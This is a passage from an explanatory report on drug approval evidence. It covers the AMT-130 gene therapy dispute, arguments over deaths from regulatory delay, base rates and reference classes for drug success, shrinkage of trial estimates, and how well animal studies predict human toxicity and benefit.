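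The approval may be reasonable even if the survival gain is doubtful. The drug can cause permanent hearing loss, and the FDA requires its most serious kind of warning about this. If a family considers the hearing loss and the injections as bad as losing a year of life, and the drug works as well as the medians suggest, the child gains 3.6 years, or 2.6 after subtracting that burden. For that family, the drug is worth taking if the chance that the benefit is real is above 1 ÷ 3.6, or about 28%. The survival results probably justify a higher figure, though given the randomised trial, no one should be close to certain.

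### The dispute over AMT-130

AMT-130 is an experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Surgeons deliver it into the brain in a single operation. It is meant to reduce production of huntingtin, the protein that the faulty gene makes. Its developer, uniQure (2026), tested it in a small American study that randomly assigned 16 patients to one of two doses and 10 to a sham operation. Four of the sham patients got the therapy after about a year, which left too few untreated patients for a long-term comparison. The company therefore compares treated patients with an external control group from Enroll-HD, a large study that follows people with Huntington's disease over time.

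These controls were chosen using propensity scores, which estimate the probability that someone with a given age, symptoms and other recorded traits would be in the treated group rather than the registry. Comparing people with similar scores balances the recorded traits, but people who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may also differ in unrecorded ways. Patients who know they had the surgery may try harder on tests or describe their lives more hopefully, which matters more when comparing test scores and patients' own reports than when comparing deaths.

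In September 2026, uniQure (2026) released results from four years after surgery for 12 high-dose patients. The main measure was a combined score for movement, thinking and daily function. The company compared the patients with an updated control group and, in an analysis it added afterwards, with the earlier control group.

| Control group | Slowing on the combined score | Slowing on daily function alone |
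|---|---|---|
| Updated | 44% (p = 0.144) | 61% (p = 0.008) |
| Earlier | 54% (p = 0.041) | 68% (p = 0.001) |

The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large if the therapy did nothing. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The main result meets that threshold with the earlier controls but not with the updated ones. The same release included a new three-year analysis of all 15 high-dose patients, which showed 80% slowing on the combined score.

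uniQure argues that the updated controls make the therapy look worse than it is, because of missing data and survivor bias. If people who decline quickly stop attending a registry's visits, those who remain will be unusually healthy, and a treated group will seem to gain less by comparison. This is plausible. But the company went back to the earlier controls after seeing a disappointing result, so the p-value of 0.041 is weaker evidence than it would have been if the company had planned that comparison in advance. The change from 80% to 44% could also come from luck or a fading effect, and 12 patients are too few to tell.

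The FDA has also changed its position. A senior official had called AMT-130 a "failed product", according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). In June 2026 the agency told uniQure it could apply for accelerated approval with the three-year data, as Boggs reports in *Flexibility restored?*. The reversal followed the departures of Makary and Prasad, and some analysts saw it as a sign that the new leadership was more flexible, according to Bell's *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (2026).

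The FDA accepted the application on 2 November and plans to decide by 1 May 2027. It may first hold a public meeting of outside experts, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. The company is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will get standard care, and expects to begin screening before the end of 2026. The FDA generally wants a confirmatory trial to be enrolling patients before it grants accelerated approval.

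### Whether deaths from delay count equally

Critics of the FDA often argue that it should treat deaths from delay as seriously as deaths from a bad drug. The argument runs as follows:

1. A patient who dies because a good drug was unavailable loses as much as one who dies from a bad drug.
2. A regulator exists to protect patients' health, so it should weigh losses by their size, whatever their cause.
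3. Regulators in practice give too little weight to deaths from delay.
4. They should therefore accept weaker evidence for drugs that might prevent many deaths.

If two patients lose the same amount of life, it is hard to deny that a death from withholding an effective drug is as bad as a death from approving a harmful one. The claim that regulators give more weight to deaths from harmful drugs needs evidence. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues for it in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015). When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers can name the victims and blame the agency. When it rejects a drug that would have saved people, no one can tell which patients would have lived, and Tabarrok describes them as buried in an "invisible graveyard". He concludes that officials who want to avoid blame will be too cautious.

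Omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from inaction, could also push officials toward withholding a drug. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about an imaginary vaccine that could itself kill a child. Many were reluctant to use it even when the disease was much more likely to kill. Other psychologists have since argued that the wording of such questions exaggerated the bias. Officials who spend months on an application may also behave differently from people answering questions about an imaginary vaccine.

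Tabarrok's account of the incentives is convincing but incomplete. Officials face pressure to approve drugs too, because patients with a fatal disease can organise and companies lobby. The FDA's reversal on AMT-130 shows that its caution also depends on who runs it.

He adds that a mistaken approval is easier to correct than a mistaken rejection, because doctors go on learning about a drug after approval, whereas a rejected drug usually disappears. If adrabetadex works, it is an exception, though it took almost six years to return. But correcting a mistaken approval can also be slow, because once a drug is on the market, few parents would enter their child in a trial where she might get a sham procedure instead.

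One reply to the argument is that approvals are useful only if people trust them. Most doctors cannot check the evidence for every drug they prescribe. If approved drugs often turned out to be useless, patients might start refusing good ones. If one patient in ten refused a drug that adds 15 months of life, the average loss across all patients would be a month and a half. This loss is also in patients' lives, so a regulator can count it alongside the harm of delay. Rejecting good drugs can also damage trust.

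Another reply is that regulators who relied on estimates of deaths from delay would be easy to mislead and hard to hold to account. After a bad approval, a legislature or court can examine the evidence and ask why officials accepted it. But a company can produce a large estimate of deaths from delay for any drug by assuming that it works. Publishing the whole calculation behind an estimate, including the assumed chance of success, would partly remedy this by letting outsiders challenge it.

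Many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that a regulator has a stronger duty not to cause harm than to provide benefits. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that only the size of a loss matters. People who hold this view can give extra weight to the harm from a bad drug. For the man's drug, approval has a positive expected value unless that harm counts more than about nine times as much as an equal loss from delay, because 0.55 × 14.8 is about nine times 0.45 × 2. The duty matters most when a drug is unlikely to work. If this drug had only a 20% chance of working, a weight of two would be enough to justify refusing it.

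It is also unclear which decision causes harm. Approving a drug doesn't make anyone take it, but a regulator that refuses approval uses the law to keep the drug from people who want it, which is more than standing by while the disease kills them. The duty not to cause harm is a weaker objection when adults understand the risks and consent to them. Young children with NPC may lose their hearing from adrabetadex and cannot consent to that risk, which is a reason for more caution, though they cannot consent to going without the drug either.

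## Estimating the chance of success from similar drugs

The calculations so far all required a probability that the drug works, and most used an assumed value. Before looking at a drug's own trial, researchers can get a starting estimate from what happened to similar drugs. They choose a reference class, which is a set of past drugs comparable to the new one, and calculate the share that succeeded, called the base rate. They also estimate how large the benefits were, because a drug that adds a week of life and one that adds two years can both count as successes. Then they adjust for how the new drug differs from them.

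### Counting past successes

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and half of patients die within two to three years. Riluzole, the only drug with a worldwide licence for slowing the disease, extends life by two or three months on average, according to *Clinical trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*.

*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* (Cho, Sorets and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of past ALS trials, taken from a commercial database, to estimate what a fund investing in new ALS drugs might earn. Of 22 phase 2 trials, 12 succeeded, as did 5 of 13 phase 3 trials and 5 of 7 applications for approval. Multiplying the three success rates gives a 15% chance that a drug entering phase 2 will reach the market.

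These counts are so small that luck could have changed the shares considerably. Two more successes in phase 2 would have raised the phase 2 share from 55% to 64%, close to the 65% that Pharmaceutical Technology quotes from another database. Allowing for chance in all three steps, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The three shares also come from partly different drugs, since at least two of the seven applications were for drugs with no successful phase 3 trial in the count.

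A cruder count gives a lower estimate. *ALS Clinical Trials Review* (Petrov, Mansfield and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers had tried over 60 drugs against ALS since riluzole's approval in 1995, with almost no success. If edaravone, which the FDA approved in 2017, was the only one to succeed, the base rate is under 2%. That is probably too low for a drug entering phase 2, because some of the 60 were still in trials and others may never have reached that phase.

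### Which drugs are similar enough

Every drug belongs to many reference classes, and the base rate depends on which one researchers choose. This is called the reference-class problem. For example, a gene therapy for ALS that is about to enter phase 2 belongs to all six classes in the table, which shows the chance of approval for each. The ALS figure comes from Cho and colleagues, and the figure for cell and gene therapies comes from *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*. The others come from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which used records on more than 21,000 compounds.

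The last column shows what each base rate becomes if the therapy succeeds in a trial like the man's, which multiplies the odds by about 11. These figures assume, for now, that approval means a drug works.

| Reference class | Chance of approval from phase 2 | Chance after a successful small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases other than cancer | 23.8% | 77% |
| All diseases of the brain and nerves | 19.5% | 72% |
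| Cell and gene therapies | 16.0% | 67% |
| ALS | 15.0% | 66% |
| All rare diseases | 12.7% | 61% |
| Rare diseases of the brain and nerves | 8.3% | 49% |

The highest base rate is almost three times the lowest, which is enough to change a decision. Suppose the break-even chance is 14%, as in an earlier example. Before the trial, someone who relied on the first row would take the therapy, while someone who relied on the last would refuse it. After a successful trial, both would take it.

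Choosing the right class is a matter of judgement. A narrow class resembles the drug more closely but contains fewer examples, and the 8.3% rate comes from only 8 approvals among 96 development programmes. One compromise is to count a broader class as a limited number of extra cases. If the 19.5% rate for all brain and nerve diseases is given the weight of 20 programmes, the estimate becomes (8 + 0.195 × 20) ÷ (96 + 20), or about 10%. The choice of 20 is also a judgement, but it affects the estimate less as the narrow class grows.

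### Why published success rates disagree

Researchers can also get very different rates for what sounds like the same class. Michaeli and colleagues list three estimates of the chance that an orphan drug (a drug for a rare disease) gets from phase 1 to approval: 32.9% from Hay and colleagues, using data from 2003 to 2011; 25.3% from Thomas and colleagues, for 2006 to 2015; and 6.2% from Wong and colleagues, for 2000 to 2015. By the first two estimates, orphan drugs succeed about three times as often as drugs in general, but by the third they succeed less than half as often.

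Much of the gap comes from cancer. Most of the orphan drug trials in Wong and colleagues' data were for rare cancers, where only 1.2% of programmes led to approval. Thomas and colleagues did not count cancers as rare diseases, and when Wong and colleagues left cancers out, their figure rose to 13.6%.

That is still only about half of 25.3%. Wong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier team's method, which multiplied together the shares of drugs passing each phase. Wong and colleagues instead followed each programme from start to finish, and assumed that a drug recorded in phase 3 but not in phase 2 had passed phase 2. But in their results for all drugs combined, multiplying the shares gives 6.9%, while their own method gives 13.8%. If the same pattern holds for orphan drugs, using the same method for both estimates would widen the gap. The rest of the difference more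 likely comes from the databases.

Newer figures still vary widely by disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts a drug's chance of approval when it enters phase 1 at 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

Some success rates look low only because the drugs haven't had enough time to win approval. *International comparison of availability for orphan drugs* counts how many drugs with official orphan status had been approved by the end of 2021. In the United States, 27% of drugs that got the status in 2012 had been approved, but only 0.3% of those that got it in 2021. The overall rate for the decade was 11% in the United States and 69% in South Korea. The South Korean rate is probably so much higher because companies there get orphan status much later in development, after most of the failures have dropped out.

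Missing failures can distort a base rate even more. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* (Mukaida and Maeda, 2025) covers 261 cancer drugs first tested in people in the United States between 2007 and 2017. By the time of the study, regulators had approved 27, companies had withdrawn 7, and the other 227 were still in development or had no known outcome. Counting only the drugs with a known outcome gives a success rate of 79%, while counting all of them gives 10%. Companies often don't announce that they have given up on a drug, so the true rate is probably much closer to 10%.

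### Approval and effectiveness

A patient wants to know whether a drug works, but these base rates count approvals, and some drugs that work never reach the market. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six decades of research on drug failures. About 91% of the drugs that entered human trials in the 2010s failed. Across the whole period, about 23.5% of failures were for commercial, strategic or other non-biological reasons. Excluding that share of failures raises the 2010s success rate from 9% to about 11%. This adjustment may be too large, because the 23.5% includes failures that companies did not explain.

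Regulators also approve drugs that turn out not to work. The FDA approved the ALS drug AMX0035, sold as Relyvrio. Its maker withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial found it no better than a placebo, PharmaVoice reported. How reasonable the approval looked at the time depends a good deal on whether one starts from a 5% or a 50% chance that the drug worked. Another ALS drug, Qalsody, missed the main goal of its phase 3 trial, but the FDA approved it because it lowered a marker of nerve damage, according to BioSpace. A tally of approvals would count both drugs as successes.

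Regulators don't always agree. The FDA approved edaravone but the European Medicines Agency did not, according to *Status of ALS Treatment, Insights into Therapeutic Challenges and Dilemmas*. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* reports that 28 of 65 approvals the FDA gave small companies for rare cancers had no European authorisation, though some of those companies may never have applied for one.

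Even a perfect record of trial results would not directly show how many drugs work. If w is the share of drugs that work, then

share of trials that succeed = w × power + (1 − w) × 0.025

In the ALS data, 38.5% of phase 3 trials succeeded. This implies that about 46% of the drugs worked if the trials had 80% power, but 96% worked if the trials had only 40% power. A low success rate can therefore mean that most drugs are useless, or that their benefits are too small for the trials to detect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how large the effects of past treatments were.

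### How often new cancer treatments win

*Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) describes a review of 743 trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 1955 and 2000. The reviewers concluded that 25% to 50% of new cancer treatments tested in randomised trials succeed. The range reflects two definitions of success. The new treatment was better by a statistically significant margin in 27% of 654 comparisons, and the researchers who ran the trials preferred it in 41%. It was significantly worse in 7%. A third of the comparisons were so inconclusive that either treatment could have been much better.

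These rates are far above the 5% or so for cancer drugs entering phase 1, because treatments have usually passed earlier tests before being compared with the standard. An ethical rule also makes success rates above about half unlikely. Researchers are supposed to randomise patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better, and they could hardly be unsure if new treatments almost always won.

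A patient who wants to live longer also needs to know which outcomes the new treatments improved. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared phase 3 trials by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with those of a publicly funded Canadian group. It could include unpublished trials because GSK had agreed to post all its results when it settled a lawsuit in 2004. New treatments were significantly better in 42% of GSK's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian ones.

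But 37 of GSK's 50 comparisons tested drugs for nausea, and only three used survival as the main measure. In both groups of trials, the odds of death were about 9% lower on average with the new treatment, but neither group had enough data to rule out an average benefit of zero. So 42% would be much too high as a starting estimate of the chance that a new drug will extend a patient's life.

### Why successful trials exaggerate

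van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated how large treatment effects are across medicine as a whole. They took 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, and divided each estimated effect by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The result is a Z score like the one for the man's trial. Chance alone gives Z scores a standard deviation of 1, so any spread beyond that comes from real differences between treatments. By subtracting the part due to chance, they could estimate the distribution of true effects without knowing the true effect in any single trial.

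Most true effects were small compared with the standard error. The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect, although researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%. Many treatments didn't help as much as people had hoped, so the trials were not necessarily planned badly.

An estimate that is only just statistically significant overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. A result at the threshold could come from a large effect and bad luck, or from a small effect and good luck. The second is more likely because small effects are much more common.

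The man's trial shows how selection causes this even when nobody cheats. Suppose his drug's true hazard ratio is 0.70, and many teams run the same hundred-patient trial. Their Z scores would average 1.36, which matches the drug's true effect. But only trials that score above 1.96 succeed, and those average 2.58, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.51. A doctor who heard only about the successful trials would expect the drug to add 23 months to median survival, when it adds ten.

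Later research contradicted 16% of highly cited clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 and found smaller effects than those reported in another 16%, according to *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*.

The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving the estimated effect toward zero by an amount based on past trials. If the man's trial only just succeeds, its hazard ratio will be 0.60, which would add about 16 months to median survival. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by 1.7 changes the hazard ratio to 0.74, which would add about eight and a half months.

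The right amount of shrinkage depends on the reference class, just as a base rate does. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) repeated the exercise with 178 phase 3 trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. Phase 3 trials tend to be large, and many weak drugs have dropped out before then, so the correction for a just-significant result is only 1.15. This correction would leave the man's drug with a gain of about thirteen and a half months, which is probably too hopeful for a drug in phase 2. Both corrections may also be too weak if trials with disappointing results are missing from the data.

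van Zwet and colleagues accept that many statisticians will object to treating a new cancer drug as a random draw from 23,747 trials of everything from surgery to counselling, and they offer their method as an addition to other analyses. Someone who knows more about the drug should use that knowledge. But ignoring past trials altogether amounts to assuming that enormous effects are as likely as small ones, which is harder to defend.

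### Priors from posted cancer trials

Researchers can compare a drug with more similar ones by estimating the distribution of effects for a single type of drug. This is an empirical Bayes method, meaning that the prior distribution comes from past data rather than opinion. In *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments*, the economist Zhiheng You (2026) built such a prior for immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack cancer.

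The data came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where sponsors post results. A search found 821 estimates from 87 cancer trials that reported results separately for patients with high and low levels of PD-L1, a protein that helps predict who will benefit. Most of the estimates could not be combined, because they measured different outcomes, such as survival or tumour shrinkage, and some included patients already counted in another. That left 71 usable estimates for overall survival, from 64 trials.

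The method treats each trial's estimate as a true effect plus a chance error. If the true effects have mean τ and variance V, an estimate with standard error s should follow a normal distribution with mean τ and variance V + s². A computer finds the values of τ and V that make the observed results most probable. If the results differ no more than chance would explain, V is close to zero and a new drug will probably perform like the old ones.

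Among patients with high PD-L1, the average hazard ratio was 0.76 and the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.13. With low PD-L1, the figures were 0.89 and 0.14. Suppose a small trial of a new immunotherapy reports a hazard ratio of 0.50 in patients with high PD-L1 after 58 of them have died, as in the man's trial. The standard error of that result is about 0.13, the same as the standard deviation of the true effects, so the trial and the prior get equal weight. The best estimate is halfway between 0.50 and 0.76, or 0.63.

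The prior is reliable only if the new drug is similar to the drugs it was based on. Under the prior, an immunotherapy has only about a 4% chance of not extending survival in patients with high PD-L1. That may be reasonable for another drug of a type that already works, but it is far too low for an untested type, since fewer than 5% of cancer drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. The prior leaves out drugs that failed early, because they never had a trial large enough to report survival by PD-L1 level. The estimate for patients with low PD-L1 is also uncertain, because only 12 of the 64 trials reported results for them.

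The paper uses the prior to plan trials, where an optimistic one changes the share of low-PD-L1 patients who should get the new drug only from 25% to 27%. A regulator who used the same prior to approve a drug could make a much more serious mistake.

### Adjusting for the particular drug

The last step is to adjust for the new drug's own features. Wong and colleagues found that cancer drugs had a 10.7% chance of approval when trials used a biological marker to choose patients, compared with 1.6% otherwise. Companies that have a good marker probably also understand the disease better and have more money, so the marker alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Someone who raises the odds sevenfold for the marker and then adjusts separately for the science and the sponsor will count the same advantage several times.

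A feature can also predict success without causing it. Mukaida and Maeda found that 27% of cancer drugs whose first human trials included Japan won approval, compared with 10% for the United States. The Japanese figure rests on only 22 trials, and the 20 largest drug companies ran most of them. The researchers suspect that these companies include Japan when a drug already looks promising.

Statistical models can combine many features. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, trained one that makes no prediction when its uncertainty is high. For phase 3 trials, it scored 0.90 out of 1 at separating successes from failures. But a model can rank drugs well and still overestimate every drug's chance of success, so a good prior also requires calibration, meaning that about 30% of the drugs given a 30% chance should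 succeed. A well-calibrated model can improve on a base rate by giving an estimate for the individual drug.

**Shared mechanisms.** Drugs that act in the same way tend to succeed or fail together. In 2025 two experimental ALS drugs failed, one from Denali and the other from Calico and AbbVie. Both acted on the protein eIF2B, according to Sygnature Discovery's *Delivering for ALS patients*. Suppose there had been a 20% chance that acting on this protein helps people with ALS, and that each drug had a 50% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The first drug's chance of success was then 10%. After two failures, the chance that the approach works falls to about 6%, and a third drug of the same kind has only about a 3% chance of success. If the failed drugs had acted in an unrelated way, the third drug's chance would have stayed near 10%. The failures would also lower these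 estimates less if the doses had been too low to affect the protein.

Links like these make the results of a group of drugs much less predictable. Cho and colleagues modelled 20 ALS drugs, each with a 15% chance of approval. If the drugs' results were independent, the chance that all 20 failed would be 4%. With the correlations they assumed, which were strongest between drugs developed by similar methods, that chance was 22%.

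Data on older drugs of the same type can also reveal dangers that a small trial would miss. Suppose 2% of patients who took the older drugs had liver failure, but none of the fifty patients on the new drug did. If the new drug is just as dangerous, there is still a 36% chance of seeing no cases among fifty patients. Someone who thought before the trial that the drug was equally likely to have the 2% risk or none should now put the chance that it has the risk at 27%, which makes the expected risk about 0.5%. The older data should count for more if the harm comes from the way all these drugs work than if it comes from the chemistry of one of them.

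A drug can also have dangers that no similar drug had. Michaeli and colleagues cite a study of 214 orphan drugs from 1999 to 2008, in which 69% had changes to the safety section of their label after approval. Some of these changes were minor, but others added serious warnings or led to the drug's withdrawal. An estimate of expected harm should therefore include some chance of a side effect that nobody has seen yet.

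## What animal studies add to the estimate

Before anyone takes a new drug, its sponsor tests it on animals, usually rodents and a larger species such as dogs or monkeys. These studies can reveal dangers that similar drugs did not have and provide early evidence that the drug might work. Neither kind of evidence is fully reliable, so it makes sense to treat an animal study like a medical test with known error rates.

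Suppose the question is whether a drug causes a certain kind of harm in people. The sensitivity of animal studies is the share of harmful drugs that also harm the animals. Their specificity is the share of harmless drugs that leave the animals unharmed. Together they give a likelihood ratio for each result:

- harm seen in animals: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- no harm seen in animals: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

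### Predicting harm

*Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies, compared animal and human results for 182 drugs and found that the animal studies had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.48 ÷ 0.16, or 3.0, when animals show the harm, and 0.52 ÷ 0.84, or 0.62, when they don't. If a drug had a 10% chance of causing a serious toxicity, seeing that toxicity in animals would raise the chance to 25%, and not seeing it would lower the chance only to about 6%.

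For the woman in the earlier example, the drug had an expected net benefit of 1.8 months. Suppose it might also have a liver toxicity that would shorten patients' lives by six months on average. A 10% chance of this toxicity subtracts 0.6 months from the expected benefit. A clean animal study would reduce that expected loss to about 0.4 months, and a bad one would increase it to 1.5. Even after a bad result, she could still expect to gain about 0.3 months from the drug, but an otherwise healthy person with a mild illness could not expect to benefit.

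Clean animal studies are often less reassuring than they seem. In the IQ consortium's data, when animals showed no toxicity, people had none 86% of the time. But the consortium's figures imply that only about 20% of the possible toxicities occurred in people at all, so always predicting "no toxicity", whatever the animal results, would have been right about 80% of the time.

The same kind of figure can look bad when harm is common. Atkins, George and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, studied 108 cancer drugs in phase 1 trials. When animals showed no toxicity of a given type, the median chance that patients had none was 50%. But 97% of the drugs caused digestive problems in at least one patient, so an animal study that found no digestive problems was almost certain to be wrong. Likelihood ratios are more useful here because they don't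 depend directly on how common the harm is.

How much a bad animal result matters also depends on the type of harm. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, calculated likelihood ratios from records on 7,565 drugs. For whole organ systems, most ratios were low or moderate. The ratio was above 10 for infections, below 5 for immune, kidney and muscle problems, and lower still for the nervous system. Monkeys were the best guide overall, with a median ratio of about 4.

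Specific findings had much higher ratios. Some differed between small molecules, which chemists can make, and biologics, such as antibodies, which come from living cells.

| Finding in animals | Likelihood ratio, small molecules | Likelihood ratio, biologics |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | 20 | 45 |
| Low count of certain white blood cells | 16 | 22 |
| High blood calcium | 74 | 30 |
| Diabetes | 106 | 35 |

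The vague label "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage) had a ratio of 2.2, while hepatitis caused by the immune system had a ratio of 322. The best warning sign in an animal can also differ from the symptom patients get. Rats cannot vomit, but stomach inflammation in rats predicts vomiting in people, with a ratio of about 36.

The highest ratios are probably exaggerated. Liu and Fan had to count a toxicity as absent if nobody had recorded it. A heavily studied drug will have more toxicities on record in both animals and people, which makes the two agree more often. The records also don't show how severe or frequent each toxicity was.

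Finding no harm in animals was again weak evidence of safety, since for most organ systems it hardly changed the estimated chance of harm in people. One reason is that animals may lack whatever causes the harm. For example, animal studies of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, missed a severe side effect because it is caused by a virus that rodents don't carry (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*).

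### From animal doses to human doses

A result in animals is only informative if the dose is comparable to the one people will take. Small animals usually clear a drug faster for their weight, so a rat can often tolerate more per kilogram than a person can. A common rule for converting doses in milligrams per kilogram is

human dose = animal dose × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^(1/3)

A 70-kilogram man weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat, and the cube root of 280 is about 6.5. If 100 mg/kg is the highest dose that does rats no serious harm, dividing it by 6.5 gives an equivalent dose for him of about 15 mg/kg. Researchers then usually divide by a safety factor of ten, so the first human dose would be about 1.5 mg/kg.

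The rule can fail badly if the drug acts differently in the two species. In 2006, six healthy volunteers took TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at about 1/500 of the dose per kilogram that monkeys had tolerated. All six had a severe immune reaction and organ failure. Researchers now stagger the first doses so they can stop after one person is harmed.

Animals often get far higher doses of a drug than any patient would, and harm seen only at those doses should count for less. Liu and Fan therefore repeated their analysis using only cases where blood levels of the drug in animals and people were within a factor of ten of each other. Animal results were significantly linked to human ones for 94 toxicities, compared with 850 in the full data. Many databases don't record blood levels, so the drop doesn't mean that the other links were false.

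### Drugs that never reach people

Companies often drop a drug that harms animals, and then nobody learns whether it would have harmed people. This makes it hard to judge how well animal tests predict harm. If companies drop 60% of the drugs that harm animals, for example, at most 40% of those drugs are ever tested in people.

| | Dangerous to people | Harmless to people |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs tested on animals | 100 | 100 |
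| Harmed animals, and companies dropped them | 42 | 21 |
| Harmed animals, but reached human trials | 28 | 14 |
| Did not harm animals, and reached human trials | 30 | 65 |

The animal tests detected 70 of the 100 dangerous drugs and cleared 65 of the 100 harmless ones. But researchers who saw only the drugs that reached human trials would calculate a sensitivity of 48% (28 of 58) and a specificity of 82% (65 of 79). These are close to the IQ Consortium's figures, so real animal tests could be much better at detecting dangerous drugs than those figures suggest, and worse at clearing harmless ones.

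This is less of a problem for a patient, because her drug has already reached human trials. If her starting estimate also comes from drugs that reached human trials, the IQ ratios are the right ones to use with it. Those ratios would mislead someone deciding whether to replace animal tests.

Atkins and colleagues also point out that when a drug harms animals, doctors may prevent the same harm in people by lowering the dose or monitoring patients closely. The animal result then looks like a false alarm, although it was useful.

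### Using animal results in a first human trial

A statistical model can use animal results in a first human trial without treating animals as equivalent to patients. Researchers convert the animal doses to human ones, estimate how the rate of toxicity rises with dose, and use the result as a prior distribution for people. They also assign some probability to the animals being a poor guide, in which case the model uses a much vaguer prior. As patients' results come in, Bayes' rule updates both the estimated rate of toxicity and the weight on the animal data.

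Suppose one of 20 dogs had a serious toxicity at the equivalent of the planned human dose, and researchers think there is a 50% chance that dogs are a good guide to toxicity in people. If they are, the 20 dogs count as much as 20 patients. If they aren't, every toxicity rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any patient takes the drug. The table shows the estimated rate after six patients have taken it.

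| Use of the dog data | No patient has the toxicity | Two patients have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the dogs | 13% | 38% |
| Count each dog as a patient | 4% | 12% |
| 50% chance that dogs are a good guide | 5% | 32% |

The chance that dogs are a good guide rises to 84% if no patient has the toxicity, because the patients' results then resemble the dogs'. It falls to 22% if two patients have it, and the model then gives the dog data little weight. Pooling the dog and patient data in that case would put the estimated risk of toxicity at 12%, which could lead researchers to raise a dose that had just harmed a third of the people who took it.

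The starting probability is a judgement, and it matters when there are so few patients. If researchers had begun 90% sure that dogs were a good guide, the estimate after two toxicities would be 19% instead of 32%. With a safety limit of 25%, they would then keep the dose instead of reducing it.

### Predicting benefit

Good animal results add little to an estimate of whether a drug will help patients, because most drugs that enter human trials have already looked promising in animals and the base rates for those drugs include this evidence. Someone who starts from the 15% success rate for ALS drugs entering phase 2 shouldn't raise it just because the new drug also helped mice.

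Ineichen and colleagues combined 122 reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of the 281 therapies first tested on animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study and 40% a randomised trial, but only 5% had won approval. Only 1% of the 166 therapies for heart and circulatory diseases, including stroke, won approval, compared with about 10% of the rest.

The same review reported 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and people. This figure is the share of human studies that were positive divided by the share of animal studies that were. If 80% of the animal studies of a drug are positive and 69% of the human studies are, the ratio is 0.86, whether or not the drug works. Concordance of 86% is therefore compatible with 5% approval, and it doesn't mean that animal studies correctly predicted the human result for 86% of therapies.

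Both shares can be high even for drugs that don't work. Many of the early human studies were small and had no control group, and the reviewers accepted the original researchers' conclusions about whether a therapy had helped. Results were positive in 79% of animal studies and 62% of clinical studies, but in only 50% of randomised trials, which are stricter. The ratio for neurological diseases was a nearly perfect 0.99, yet more than 99% of Alzheimer's trials have failed, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

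Ineichen and colleagues thought weak early studies were a more likely explanation than strict approval rules holding back good treatments. *The 5% Problem* notes that some therapies also fail for lack of money or because they are hard to manufacture. In 31% of cases, the first animal study came out after the first human one, so it couldn't have predicted the human result.

These figures put a rough limit on how informative a typical positive animal study can be. Suppose 5 of every 100 therapies work, and all 5 look good in animals. If 79 of the 100 look good in total, then 74 of the 95 that don't work, or 78%, also look good. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3, so a positive study raises the chance that a therapy works from 5% to only 6%. If 25 of the 100 worked, the ratio would still be only about 1.4. A large, carefully blinded experiment could be more informative, because ineffective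 therapies would pass it less often.

Few animal experiments are that careful. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rodents and rabbits. Only 18% clearly used a sound method to randomise animals into groups. Without one, a researcher might pick the easiest rats to catch for one group, and those may be the weakest. Only 34% clearly kept the people judging the results from knowing which animals had been treated. Someone who hopes a drug works may score a treated rat's walking more generously.

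Publication bias makes the problem worse. If 20 laboratories test a useless drug and only the two with positive results publish them, a doctor will find two studies in favour of the drug and none against it.

The hormone progesterone worked for brain injury in dozens of rodent studies, but then failed in two phase 3 trials with about 2,000 patients in total. Repeated success is weaker evidence when every laboratory makes the same mistakes or uses animals that differ from patients in the same way. Researchers often test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4 minutes.

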